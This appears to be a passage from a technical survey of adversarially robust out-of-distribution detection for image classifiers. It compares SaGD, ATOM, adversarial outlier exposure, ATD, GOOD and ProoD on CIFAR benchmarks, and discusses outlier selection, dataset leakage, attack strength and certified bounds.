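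SaGD first alters the labelled images with an attack called Jitter. Jitter rescales the logits so that very large or very small ones do not stall the attack, adds random noise to its objective, and reduces the perturbation once the predicted label has changed. The network then maps its features into two curved spaces, the surface of a sphere and a hyperbolic space, which suits data with a hierarchy of categories. On the sphere, the loss pulls images of a class towards a shared centre and pushes the centres of different classes apart. In the hyperbolic space, the loss pulls images of the same class together. A third loss, cross-entropy, trains the network to predict the labels.

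The smoothing comes from sharpness-aware minimisation. Leaving aside the corrections for curved spaces, each update works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current parameters θ.
2. Move a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to θ* = θ + ρ∇*L*(θ)/‖∇*L*(θ)‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ*, return to θ, and use this second gradient for the training step.

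If the loss rises steeply near θ, the second gradient steers training towards flatter regions. When the system is in use, the detection score is the distance between an image's features and those of its *k*-th nearest training image, and the system rejects the image if this distance is large.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over six OOD datasets. The attacks perturb both in-distribution and OOD inputs, with a budget of 8/255.

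| Test | CIFAR-10, ATD | CIFAR-10, SaGD | CIFAR-100, ATD | CIFAR-100, SaGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.15 | 95.77 | 82.90 | 87.26 |
| FGSM | 90.70 | 92.99 | 76.37 | 86.78 |
| PGD, ten steps | 79.63 | 94.70 | 66.18 | 88.13 |
| Jitter | 87.60 | 95.05 | 80.07 | 88.15 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 79.69 | 95.80 | 76.06 | 87.32 |

Averaged over the unaltered images and five attacks, SaGD's FPR95 was 27.7% on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42.6% and 67.6% for ATD. On these figures, SaGD is far ahead of HALO, but the attacks were not adapted to SaGD. PGD, FGSM and the others are standard attacks on the predicted label, while SaGD's detector uses the distance to training images. An adapted attack would move the features of an in-distribution image, such as a horse, away from the training images and those of an out-of-distribution image, such as a house number, towards them. The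 paper describes no such attack. The attacks it calls "adaptive" are AutoAttack, under which SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 93.0%, and a form of PGD that adapts its own step size.

The attacks appear to have been weak. On CIFAR-100, SaGD had a higher AUROC under PGD, Jitter and Carlini–Wagner than on unaltered images, so those attacks did not damage the detector. ATD also seems to have faced a weaker attack in the SaGD experiments than in the HALO benchmark, where the attack targeted ATD's own score. In HALO, its AUROC with both groups attacked was between 38.8% and 46.0% on TinyImageNet, Places365 and textures. In the SaGD experiments, it averaged 79.6% under PGD on six collections that include the same three. Differences in training could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

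The sharpness step also contributed less than the title suggests. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 94.83% for the full method, 94.48% without sharpness-aware minimisation and 80.37% without the Jitter attack in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation had a clearer effect on FPR95, lowering it from 32.4% to 27.7%. When Li and colleagues replaced Jitter with PGD in training, the AUROC was 95.2% under FGSM but only 60.3% on unaltered images. A detector that separates the two groups much better after an attack than before may be responding to traces of the attack. An attacker targeting the distance score would not have to leave those traces.

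## Choosing the outlier images

In HALO's ablation, adding outliers improved detection far more than the helper term did. But the training outliers are only a sample of possible OOD images, and a deployed classifier will receive others. How much protection carries over to those depends on which outliers the designer chooses.

### What makes an outlier useful

Training lowers the outlier loss through whichever difference most easily separates the outliers from the labelled images. If the outliers are blurrier or have different colours, the network can separate them by that difference alone, without learning anything about objects. Outliers should therefore share low-level statistics with the labelled images, and resolution is the simplest to match. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers only for classifiers of 32-pixel images. For larger images they used ImageNet-22K,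 because the tiny images had too little detail.

The outlier set must also contain no images from the training classes. An unlabelled horse among the outliers trains a CIFAR-10 network to give "horse" a probability of 10% when it should be nearly 100%. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but other pictures of the same class are harder to find, and class names don't always match. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for trains, while Tiny ImageNet, a low-resolution subset of ImageNet, has one for bullet trains. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared the two datasets' classes using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. It dropped 42 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes because each matched a CIFAR-100 class or was a type of one. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, removed 2,502 individual Tiny ImageNet images for the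 same reason.

Finally, some outliers should be close to the class boundaries. If the network already gives every class equal probability on an outlier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is zero, so processing the image takes computation without contributing to the weight update. Choosing outliers near the boundaries conflicts with the need to exclude the training classes, because the unlabelled images most similar to a picture of a horse are other pictures of horses.

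The four common kinds of outliers handle these requirements differently:

| Outliers | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | Needs no image collection and contains no objects | The network stays confident on unfamiliar photographs |
| Natural images | Resemble the training images | They may contain training or test classes, or be recognisable by their source |
| Mined natural images | Training concentrates on outliers the network finds hard | The hardest ones may belong to the training classes |
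| Generated images | Need no outlier set and can lie close to the classes | The generator may draw real class members or leave recognisable traces |

The blurred noise of Hein and colleagues ran into the first of these risks on CIFAR-10, which is why most later work uses photographs.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

For CIFAR classifiers, those photographs usually came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which outlier exposure, RATIO, ALOE and ATOM all used. Their low-level statistics matched CIFAR's almost perfectly, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the same collection.

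Researchers at MIT and New York University built 80 Million Tiny Images by automatically collecting images from internet search engines, using nouns from WordNet as search terms. In 2020, Abeba Birhane, then a PhD student in Dublin, found racist and misogynistic labels in it, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* adds that it contained pornographic images, some taken without consent. Its creators withdrew it, apologised, and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In their statement, which The Next Web (2020) reproduces, they explain that the set is too large, and its images too small, for people to check it reliably by hand.

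Repeating the early experiments exactly would require data that its creators have asked everyone to delete. Researchers now use substitutes. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024), for example, takes its outliers for CIFAR from ImageNet-RC, a set of about 1.28 million shrunken ImageNet photographs, or from the smaller TIN-597. Researchers still use some of the withdrawn images, though. The 500,000 extra labelled images in the HALO experiments came from the same collection, as did CIFAR-10, which is still the standard dataset.

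Changing the outlier set can change the results considerably. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaced Tiny Images with ImageNet-RC for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and FPR95 on unaltered OOD images fell from 32.30% to 15.49%. A new method trained on ImageNet photographs could therefore look better than an old one solely because of its outliers. A fair comparison requires retraining the old method on the new outliers and retuning its settings.

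### When outliers and test images share a source

In the HALO benchmark, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.97% on unaltered Tiny ImageNet images, but only 93.18% on scenes from Places365 and 96.58% on textures. The Tiny ImageNet score is suspiciously high, because Tiny ImageNet shows objects, as CIFAR-10 does, and so should be harder to tell from CIFAR-10 than scenes or textures are.

The outliers in that benchmark came from TIN-597, which contains no Tiny ImageNet classes despite its name. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They removed 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which left 597. In the first version of their benchmark, the outliers and test images shared classes, which turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

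Shared classes therefore don't explain the 99.97%, but a shared source might. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, while CIFAR-10 does not. A network could learn to recognise traces of how ImageNet pictures were made and reject every Tiny ImageNet picture, whatever it shows. These traces would not help it reject CIFAR-100 pictures, which come from the same source as CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure scored 90.63% on CIFAR-100.

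Further results in *OpenOOD v1.5* fit this explanation. The next table compares outlier exposure with the confidence score of an ordinary network. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over three runs. For each CIFAR classifier, the harder OOD sets are Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset.

| Training data | Outliers | Harder sets, ordinary | Harder sets, outlier exposure | Easier sets, ordinary | Easier sets, outlier exposure |
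|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Other 800 ImageNet classes | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

In the last row, the training images and the outliers both come from ImageNet, so the network cannot separate them by their source. Here, outlier exposure gained only 1.5 points on the harder sets and lost 1.1 on the easier ones. The shared source is probably not the only reason for these results, because the ImageNet training set also has larger images and more classes than CIFAR-10.

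The overall effect on the HALO benchmark is small. Without Tiny ImageNet, outlier exposure's average AUROC on unaltered images drops from 96.6% to 95.9%, and HALO's stays at about 91%. HALO scored 7.2 points higher on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, but TRADES, which trains without outliers, also scored 5.2 points higher, so Tiny ImageNet is somewhat easier for these networks even without outlier training.

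The early experiments had a different kind of leak. Tiny Images covers so many nouns that it must contain pictures of many CIFAR-100 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but not other pictures of the same kinds of objects. So when CIFAR-100 supplies the OOD test images, some of its classes are not really new to a network trained with Tiny Images as outliers.

To avoid both leaks, a designer can assign whole classes, not just individual images, to either training or testing, and include at least one OOD test set from a different source than the outliers. The images used for tuning need the same separation. Zhang and colleagues reserve 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for tuning. They provide no outlier set for classifiers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because they could hardly find outliers that don't overlap with the test images.

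### How ATOM selects outliers

Most images in a large outlier set are easy to reject. A CIFAR-10 network soon learns to reject pictures of text pages, and training on more of them adds little. ATOM searches for more useful outliers before every epoch. Its detection score is the probability of its extra class. For CIFAR-10, one round of this search works as follows.

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the outlier set.
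2. Run them through the current network and record the probability of the extra class for each.
3. Sort them from the lowest probability to the highest. The images at the top of the list look most familiar to the network.
4. Skip the first 50,000 and keep the next 100,000.
5. Train for one epoch on the unaltered labelled images and the selected outliers. For half of the outliers in each batch, first run a PGD attack that lowers the probability of the extra class.

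The selection starts again before the next epoch, because outliers that were hard for the network may be easy after more training. Scoring the candidates takes 400,000 forward passes, or eight for each CIFAR-10 training image, but needs no gradients.

The fourth step protects against contamination. An unlabelled horse image in the outlier set will have a low probability for the extra class and land near the top of the list, where ATOM skips the first 50,000 images. The fraction skipped, *q*, is 0.125 here and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, where ATOM skips 200,000 images. Chen and colleagues chose both values on held-out Tiny Images instead of the OOD test sets.

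They tested ATOM on six OOD datasets and altered only the OOD images, using a PGD attack and corruptions that might occur naturally. For the corruptions, they made 75 versions of each image, from 15 types of corruption at five strengths, and kept the one that the detector scored as most in-distribution. The table gives the average FPR95 as a percentage.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attacked | Corrupted and attacked |
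|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 3.66 | 56.25 | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 12.28 | 66.93 | 74.45 | 96.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM, random outliers | 2.65 | 42.28 | 44.31 | 65.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM, no attacks in training | 1.87 | 30.58 | 99.90 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69 | 25.26 | 20.55 | 38.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 49.21 | 99.96 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
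| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 50.93 | 99.53 | 76.27 | 99.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM, random outliers | 51.50 | 99.70 | 70.33 | 99.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM, no attacks in training | 36.94 | 98.17 | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30 | 93.15 | 38.72 | 93.44 |

Mining alone doesn't protect against attacks, but adding it to training on attacked outliers roughly halves the FPR95. On CIFAR-100 it also helps considerably with unaltered images, but ATOM still accepted 93.15% of OOD images that were corrupted but not attacked. The results on unaltered images probably overstate how well all the methods perform, because one of the six collections, a resized version of the LSUN scenes, contains such obvious artefacts that Zhang and colleagues exclude it from their benchmark.

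The best value of *q* depends on how much the outlier set overlaps with the training classes. Each cell below gives the FPR95 on unaltered and on attacked OOD images.

| Training data | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.125 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.07 / 7.02 | 1.30 / 39.61 | 1.36 / 52.39 | 2.11 / 59.72 | 2.91 / 66.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24 / 36.80 | 1.69 / 20.55 | 2.34 / 24.93 | 4.03 / 22.39 | 5.35 / 21.87 |
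| CIFAR-100 | 44.38 / 68.32 | 26.91 / 34.66 | 32.43 / 40.37 | 32.30 / 38.72 | 38.56 / 62.66 |

The hardest outliers (*q* = 0) work best for SVHN because tiny web images contain few house numbers. With ImageNet-RC as the outlier set, *q* = 0 was also best for the CIFAR classifiers, because ImageNet-RC contains far fewer near-duplicates of CIFAR images. A designer whose outlier set contains few images like the training data can therefore start with *q* = 0.

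The CIFAR-10 row fits the idea behind ATOM less well. At *q* = 0.75, training uses only the easiest quarter of the candidates, yet the FPR95 under attack was 21.87%, about as good as with ATOM's usual setting and half that of random selection. Leaving out the unlabelled horses seems to matter more here than finding informative outliers. But contamination cannot explain why random selection also did worse than the hardest quarter (44.31% against 36.80%), so some of these differences may be due to chance.

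Chen and colleagues also prove that mining can help in a simplified setting, where the in-distribution points follow a Gaussian in *d* dimensions and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. The detector needs on the order of *d*/γ² in-distribution points to place the ball well enough, where γ measures the margin between in-distribution and out-of-distribution points. Outliers close to the boundary reduce this to *d*/γ⁴. If most outliers are far away and a few are really in-distribution, the same learning rule no longer separates good balls from bad ones, but mining restores the result. The proof assumes many outliers. The number required grows exponentially with γ⁴ in the general case, but far fewer suffice if the useful ones are spread evenly around the boundary.

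### ATOM when the attacker alters familiar images

ATOM never attacks labelled images in training, so the network isn't trained to keep the extra class's probability low when those images are perturbed. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of this on CIFAR-10 with their budget of 8/255. ATOM's AUROC on the six OOD datasets was between 3.33% and 25.69% when they attacked only the in-distribution images, and below 3% on all six when they attacked the OOD images as well.

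ATOM did better when they attacked only the OOD images, averaging 64.6%. That is above ALOE's 59.0% but well below HALO's 79.6%.

ATOM trains on unaltered labelled images, which also leaves classification exposed to attack. Its loss has no term that keeps an attacked horse labelled "horse", so it is a method for robust OOD detection against one kind of attacker and should not be counted on for robust accuracy. Its selection procedure is more widely useful because it only decides which outliers enter the next epoch. A designer could use it with ALOE or HALO, which do attack the labelled images.

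### Generated outliers

Generating outlier images avoids the need to collect a large set of them. Lee and colleagues trained a GAN to do this in 2017, and ATD trains one together with its detector. RODEO, by Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), supplements the outlier set using pretrained image-text models, according to Lyons Keenan and colleagues. Pretrained models add a risk of leakage because they have usually learned from very large image collections, which makes it hard to guarantee that the test classes are new to the whole system.

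*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) combines generated outliers with an attack. The method is also abbreviated AOE, but unlike the AOE in the ALOE experiments, it attacks the outliers and not the labelled images.

The attack uses the energy of an image, a detection score computed from the logits *f*<sub>k</sub>:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

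Familiar images should have low energy. The horse photograph with logits of 6, 3, 2 and seven zeros has an energy of −6.08, while an image with ten logits of zero has an energy of −2.30.

1. Generate about 10,000 images with BigGAN, a GAN trained only on the in-distribution images. Draw its random inputs with a variance of 2, which makes the pictures less realistic and so less likely to show a real horse.
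2. Change each outlier *x*′ in a single step that lowers its energy, to *x*′ − ε sign(∇*E*(*x*′)), with ε = 0.5.
3. Continue training an ordinary network for ten epochs with the outlier exposure loss on the altered outliers and the usual loss on unaltered labelled images.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε is half the range and about 16 times the usual 8/255. The altered images still don't resemble the training classes.

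The attack and the loss do not quite match. Outlier exposure trains the model to give every class equal probability, but adding the same positive number to every logit lowers the energy without changing the probabilities. Ten logits of 5 give each class 10% but an energy of −7.30, which makes the input look more familiar than the horse. The results suggest this rarely happens in practice. They are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over eight OOD collections.

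| Training | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Generated outliers | 94.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| Generated outliers with random noise | 94.7 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| Generated outliers with the energy attack | 95.1 | 96.8 | 86.1 | 93.7 |

Random noise accounts for most of the improvement over unaltered generated outliers. With the energy score, it contributed 2.8 of the 3.0 points gained on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 of the 9.3 on CIFAR-100. The test images may favour noisy outliers, because two of the eight collections are pure noise. Two more are resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which Zhang and colleagues consider too easy because of their artefacts. The Mahalanobis detector, which needed no outliers, scored 95.6% on the same CIFAR-10 test.

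Other choices mattered less. Most of the gain came within three epochs, and even a small number of outliers gave reasonable results. Increasing the variance of the generator's inputs beyond 2 made little difference. Surprisingly, the single-step attack consistently worked better in training than PGD.

Botschen and colleagues also attacked the OOD test images and found that their network's AUROC stayed above chance at every budget up to 1.0. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they used another single-step attack. That attack pushed even plain outlier exposure below chance only on some collections, and only at budgets above 0.75. In the HALO benchmark, 40 PGD steps at 8/255 lowered plain outlier exposure's AUROC to about 5% or less on every collection.

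Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. Botschen and colleagues did not measure accuracy under attack, and their method doesn't train for it. They tried altering the labelled images as well, to raise their energy, but dropped this because it made performance significantly worse. RATIO, ALOE and HALO successfully attack labelled images, but they make far smaller changes and don't target the energy.

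## Using a separate detector instead of one jointly trained classifier

RATIO, ALOE and HALO use the same class probabilities to choose a label and to decide whether to accept the image. A designer can instead use two networks, a classifier that only chooses the label and a detector that only decides whether the image belongs to any of the classes.

The main argument for a separate detector is that the classifier no longer has to lose accuracy to accommodate detection. HALO's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 11 points below an ordinary network's. If attacks on in-distribution images are unlikely, a designer can keep the ordinary network and make only the detector robust. The detector can also be small, because it chooses between only two answers. A small detector makes guarantees easier to obtain, because the simplest method of proving limits on a network's output gives useful results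 only for fairly shallow networks.

The argument against a separate detector is that the two tasks require much of the same knowledge. In RATIO, training on adversarially perturbed outliers raised robust accuracy as well as AUROC, and a detector trained from scratch has to learn robust features that a robust classifier already has. A separate detector also doesn't make the classifier's labels any more robust to attack.

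### ATD's detector on robust features

ATD divides the work only in part. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2022) start with a classifier trained with HAT, the method that also supplied HALO's helper examples. They remove its last layer and use the rest, *f*, to turn images into features. A discriminator *D* takes these features and outputs the probability that the image is in-distribution. A generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into artificial outlier features. The objective is

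$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{in}}\Big[\log \min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(f(x'+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

Suppose *D* scores an attacked horse image 0.8, an attacked outlier 0.3 and a generated feature 0.4. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the three terms are −0.223, −0.178 and −0.255, which sum to −0.657. Training the discriminator raises this sum towards zero, while training the generator lowers it by making the generator produce features that *D* scores higher. If *D* scored the generated feature 0.7 instead of 0.4, the sum would fall to −1.003.

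The generator produces features rather than images because features have far fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. It is meant to cover kinds of outliers missing from the real outlier set, which consists of photographs of food. During training, Azizmalayeri and colleagues attack the real images but not the generated features, which are already made to fool the discriminator. In a two-dimensional test, attacking the generated points as well produced no robustness, perhaps because those points changed in every epoch.

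### ATD's re-test of earlier detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked earlier detectors with PGD at 8/255, using the gradient of each detector's own score. The next table gives AUROCs in per cent for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets. OpenGAN is the GAN-based detector they developed ATD from, and the vision transformer is a large network with no adversarial training. For methods tested with several detection scores, the table shows results for the score that did best when both groups were attacked.

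| Method | Unaltered | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 95.1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 2.5 |
| OpenGAN | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| Adversarial training | 77.1 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 23.2 |
| HAT | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| OSAD | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| AOE | 79.7 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 29.8 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

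Every earlier method fell below chance when the attacker could alter both groups. The attack on them had ten steps, compared with 100 for ATD, so a longer one might have lowered their scores further. With the Mahalanobis score, the vision transformer's AUROC fell from 99.5% on unaltered images to 0.0% with both groups attacked. On CIFAR-100, ATD scored 87.7% without an attack. With both groups attacked, it scored 55.3% and the best earlier method scored 36.3%.

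OSAD had looked robust because its original tests attacked the predicted label and not the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.3% for OSAD when they attacked the label, but only 54.4% when they attacked the detection score.

ATD protects the labels because the HAT classifier can still supply them. That classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.2% when the attack targeted the label and 84.7% when it targeted the detector. The tests used PGD, so the 62.2% figure may be too high.

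The ablation supports the argument for sharing features, since most of ATD's robustness depends on features trained for classification. With both groups attacked, ATD's AUROC was only 2.9% when it used features from an ordinary classifier, even though its discriminator was still trained adversarially. With HAT features and ordinary training of the discriminator, it was 51.1%. When the discriminator worked directly on images, without a feature extractor, the better of two versions reached 56.0%.

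The eight OOD collections included easy ones such as MNIST but not CIFAR-100. In the HALO benchmark, which used CIFAR-100 for the OOD images, ATD's AUROC with both groups attacked was 35%, about half as high as on the eight collections.

### Interval bounds and GOOD

All of these figures are upper bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Bitterwolf and colleagues used for their guaranteed AUROCs, gives a bound from the other side. It starts with the range each pixel value can take, from *x* − ε to *x* + ε, and works out a range for every value in the next layer, then the one after that, up to the output. For a layer with weights *W* and constants *b*, the upper limit is

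$$\overline{h} = W_+\,\overline{x} + W_-\,\underline{x} + b,$$

where *W*₊ keeps only the positive weights and *W*₋ only the negative ones. Swapping the upper and lower limits of *x* gives the lower limit of *h*. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

If a unit computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, with both inputs at 0.5 and ε = 0.1, each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the unit's value lies between 2(0.4) − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2(0.6) − 0.4 = 0.8. These limits are exact, but those for deeper layers usually aren't, because IBP treats the values in a layer as if they could vary independently. For example, if two units both equal *x*₁, their difference is always zero, yet IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the method suits shallow networks.

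Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein's training method, GOOD, certifies the classifier itself, so the classifier has to be shallow. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2022), they retrained it on CIFAR-10 and got a clean accuracy of about 87%. GOOD also has to bound the differences between all pairs of logits, and there are many more pairs with 100 classes. Using the CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-100, they never reached 25% accuracy.

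### How ProoD combines two networks

Meinke and colleagues therefore moved the certified part into a separate detector. Their system, ProoD, has an ordinary classifier with class probabilities *p*(*y*|*x*, in) and a small detector that estimates *p*(in|*x*), the probability that the image is in-distribution. If the image is out-of-distribution, ProoD assumes that all *K* classes are equally likely. The final probability of class *y* is

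$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}|x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(\text{in}|x)\big).$$

The bound on confidence follows in two steps. No probability exceeds 1, so replacing *p*(*y*|*x*, in) with 1 can only raise the right-hand side:

$$p(y|x) \le p(\text{in}|x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(\text{in}|x)\big) = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,p(\text{in}|x).$$

This holds for every image, including any altered version *x*′ of an outlier *x*. So if IBP gives a proven upper bound on *p*(in|*x*′) within the budget, substituting that bound gives a proven upper bound on the confidence. With ten classes and *p*(in|*x*′) at most 0.2, the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, even if the attack makes the classifier assign 100% probability to "horse" for an image of a house number.

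The detector computes a single number *g*(*x*) and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*g*(*x*)</sup>). Its training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\log\big(1+e^{\overline{g}(z_s)}\big),$$

where the *x*<sub>r</sub> are labelled images and the *z*<sub>s</sub> are outliers. The bar marks the IBP upper limit on *g* when each pixel value of the outlier may change by up to 0.01, or 2.55 on the 0-to-255 scale. There are no PGD attacks in this training, and the labelled images stay unaltered. A network with five convolutional layers is enough, and it takes less than a third as much memory as the classifier.

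Meinke and colleagues then hold the detector fixed and train the classifier with outlier exposure, but apply the loss to the mixed probabilities. They call this semi-joint training, and it gave stronger guarantees than training the two networks separately. The combination works because the classifier is already unsure on an unaltered house number, and if an attack makes it confident, the detector limits the combined confidence.

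The detector's final weights are all negative, which also prevents high confidence far from the data. As an input is scaled up, the outputs of the last ReLU layer stay non-negative and, under a mild condition, at least one grows without limit. The negative weights then drive *g* towards minus infinity, so *p*(in|*x*) tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/*K*.

The detector's loss gives in-distribution images and attacked outliers equal weight, which makes *p*(in|*x*) low for nearly everything and can harm detection of unaltered OOD images. Meinke and colleagues therefore added a constant Δ to *g* before training the classifier. They used Δ = 3 on CIFAR-10, which assumes that in-distribution images are *e*³, or about 20, times as common as outliers. The shift also weakens the confidence limit for each image. If an outlier's *p*(in|*x*) was at most 0.2 before the shift, it can reach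 0.83 afterwards, and the limit on its confidence rises from 28% to 85%.

### What ProoD guarantees

The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can alter only the OOD images, by up to 0.01 per pixel value. Each cell lists the AUROC on unaltered images, the AUROC under the strongest attack tried, and the guaranteed AUROC, as percentages.

| Method | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Classrooms |
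|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 91.1 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 2.7 / 0.0 |
| ACET | 93.4 | 86.0 / 4.0 / 0.0 | 99.3 / 4.6 / 0.0 | 89.2 / 3.7 / 0.0 |
| ATOM | 93.6 | 78.3 / 21.7 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 24.1 / 0.0 | 79.8 / 20.1 / 0.0 |
| GOOD | 87.4 | 76.7 / 57.1 / 47.1 | 90.8 / 76.8 / 43.4 | 97.4 / 93.6 / 70.6 |
| ProoD's detector alone | – | 62.9 / 57.8 / 57.1 | 72.6 / 66.4 / 65.6 | 78.1 / 72.3 / 71.5 |
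| ProoD | 95.0 | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1 | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3 | 100.0 / 59.7 / 58.3 |

ProoD performs almost as well on unaltered images as it would without the added protection, but its guarantee is modest, and slightly worse than chance on CIFAR-100 images. Its results under attack differ from the guaranteed figures by at most 1.4 points, so a stronger attack could lower them only slightly. GOOD withstood the attacks better but lost a lot of accuracy on unaltered images.

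The guarantee depends heavily on the training data. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the guaranteed AUROC was 17.3% on CIFAR-10 images and 19.7% on SVHN. For a restricted ImageNet classifier, it was between 57.5% and 67.4% on flowers, aircraft and cars. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including ProoD, gives a useful guarantee under attack for FPR95, which is measured at a fixed threshold.

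Meinke and colleagues broke two earlier defences, ACET and ATOM. PGD can stall on zero gradients around outliers, so they started their attacks from several altered versions of each image, including one with reduced contrast, and added Square Attack. The published networks were much less robust than the ATOM paper had claimed, so Meinke and colleagues retrained both methods for the comparison above.

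ACET's results are hard to reconcile. Bitterwolf and colleagues' own ACET network had an AUROC of 74.5% on attacked CIFAR-100 images, while the retrained one scored 4.0% at the same budget. Meinke and colleagues found that training with either method sometimes produced almost no robustness, so part of the difference may come from the training run. ATOM also did far better on CIFAR-100, with 50.3% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but its clean accuracy was 9 points below an ordinary network's.

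ProoD's guarantee limits confidence on OOD images but doesn't ensure correct labels under attack. The mixture multiplies every class probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the detector never changes which class ranks first. Franco, Korth and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ProoD's CIFAR-10 classifier and measured robust accuracies of 2.7% and 0.0% at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 8/255, respectively (*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, 2023).

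An attacker can also make ProoD reject in-distribution images. If an altered horse image lowers *p*(in|*x*) to 0.1, the confidence cannot exceed 19%, even if the classifier is certain of the label. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out to preserve clean accuracy. A designer who needs robust labels can replace the ordinary classifier with a robust one. In their experiments, adding ProoD's detector to a robust classifier improved OOD detection both with and without attacks.

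### Three later designs

Later work has tried to make detectors more robust without jointly training one classifier. DISTRO, by Franco and colleagues, puts a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduces AROS, which trains a detector whose internal state should return to the same place after a small disturbance. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, which changes only the detection score, not the network.

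The table gives their main results on CIFAR-10. The AUROCs for DISTRO and ROSS are averages over several OOD datasets, while the one for AROS is for CIFAR-100 images, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Design | ℓ∞ budget and images attacked | AUROC before and after (%) | Was the attack adapted? | Are the labels protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTRO | 0.01, OOD only | 98.7 / 83.2 | To the final score, but apparently not to the random noise | Partly |
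| AROS | 8/255, both groups | 88.2 / 76.4 | To the final score | Not measured in the main tests |
| ROSS | 8/255, one group at a time | 86.6 / 58.8 | Only in a small extra test | No |

### DISTRO and its noise

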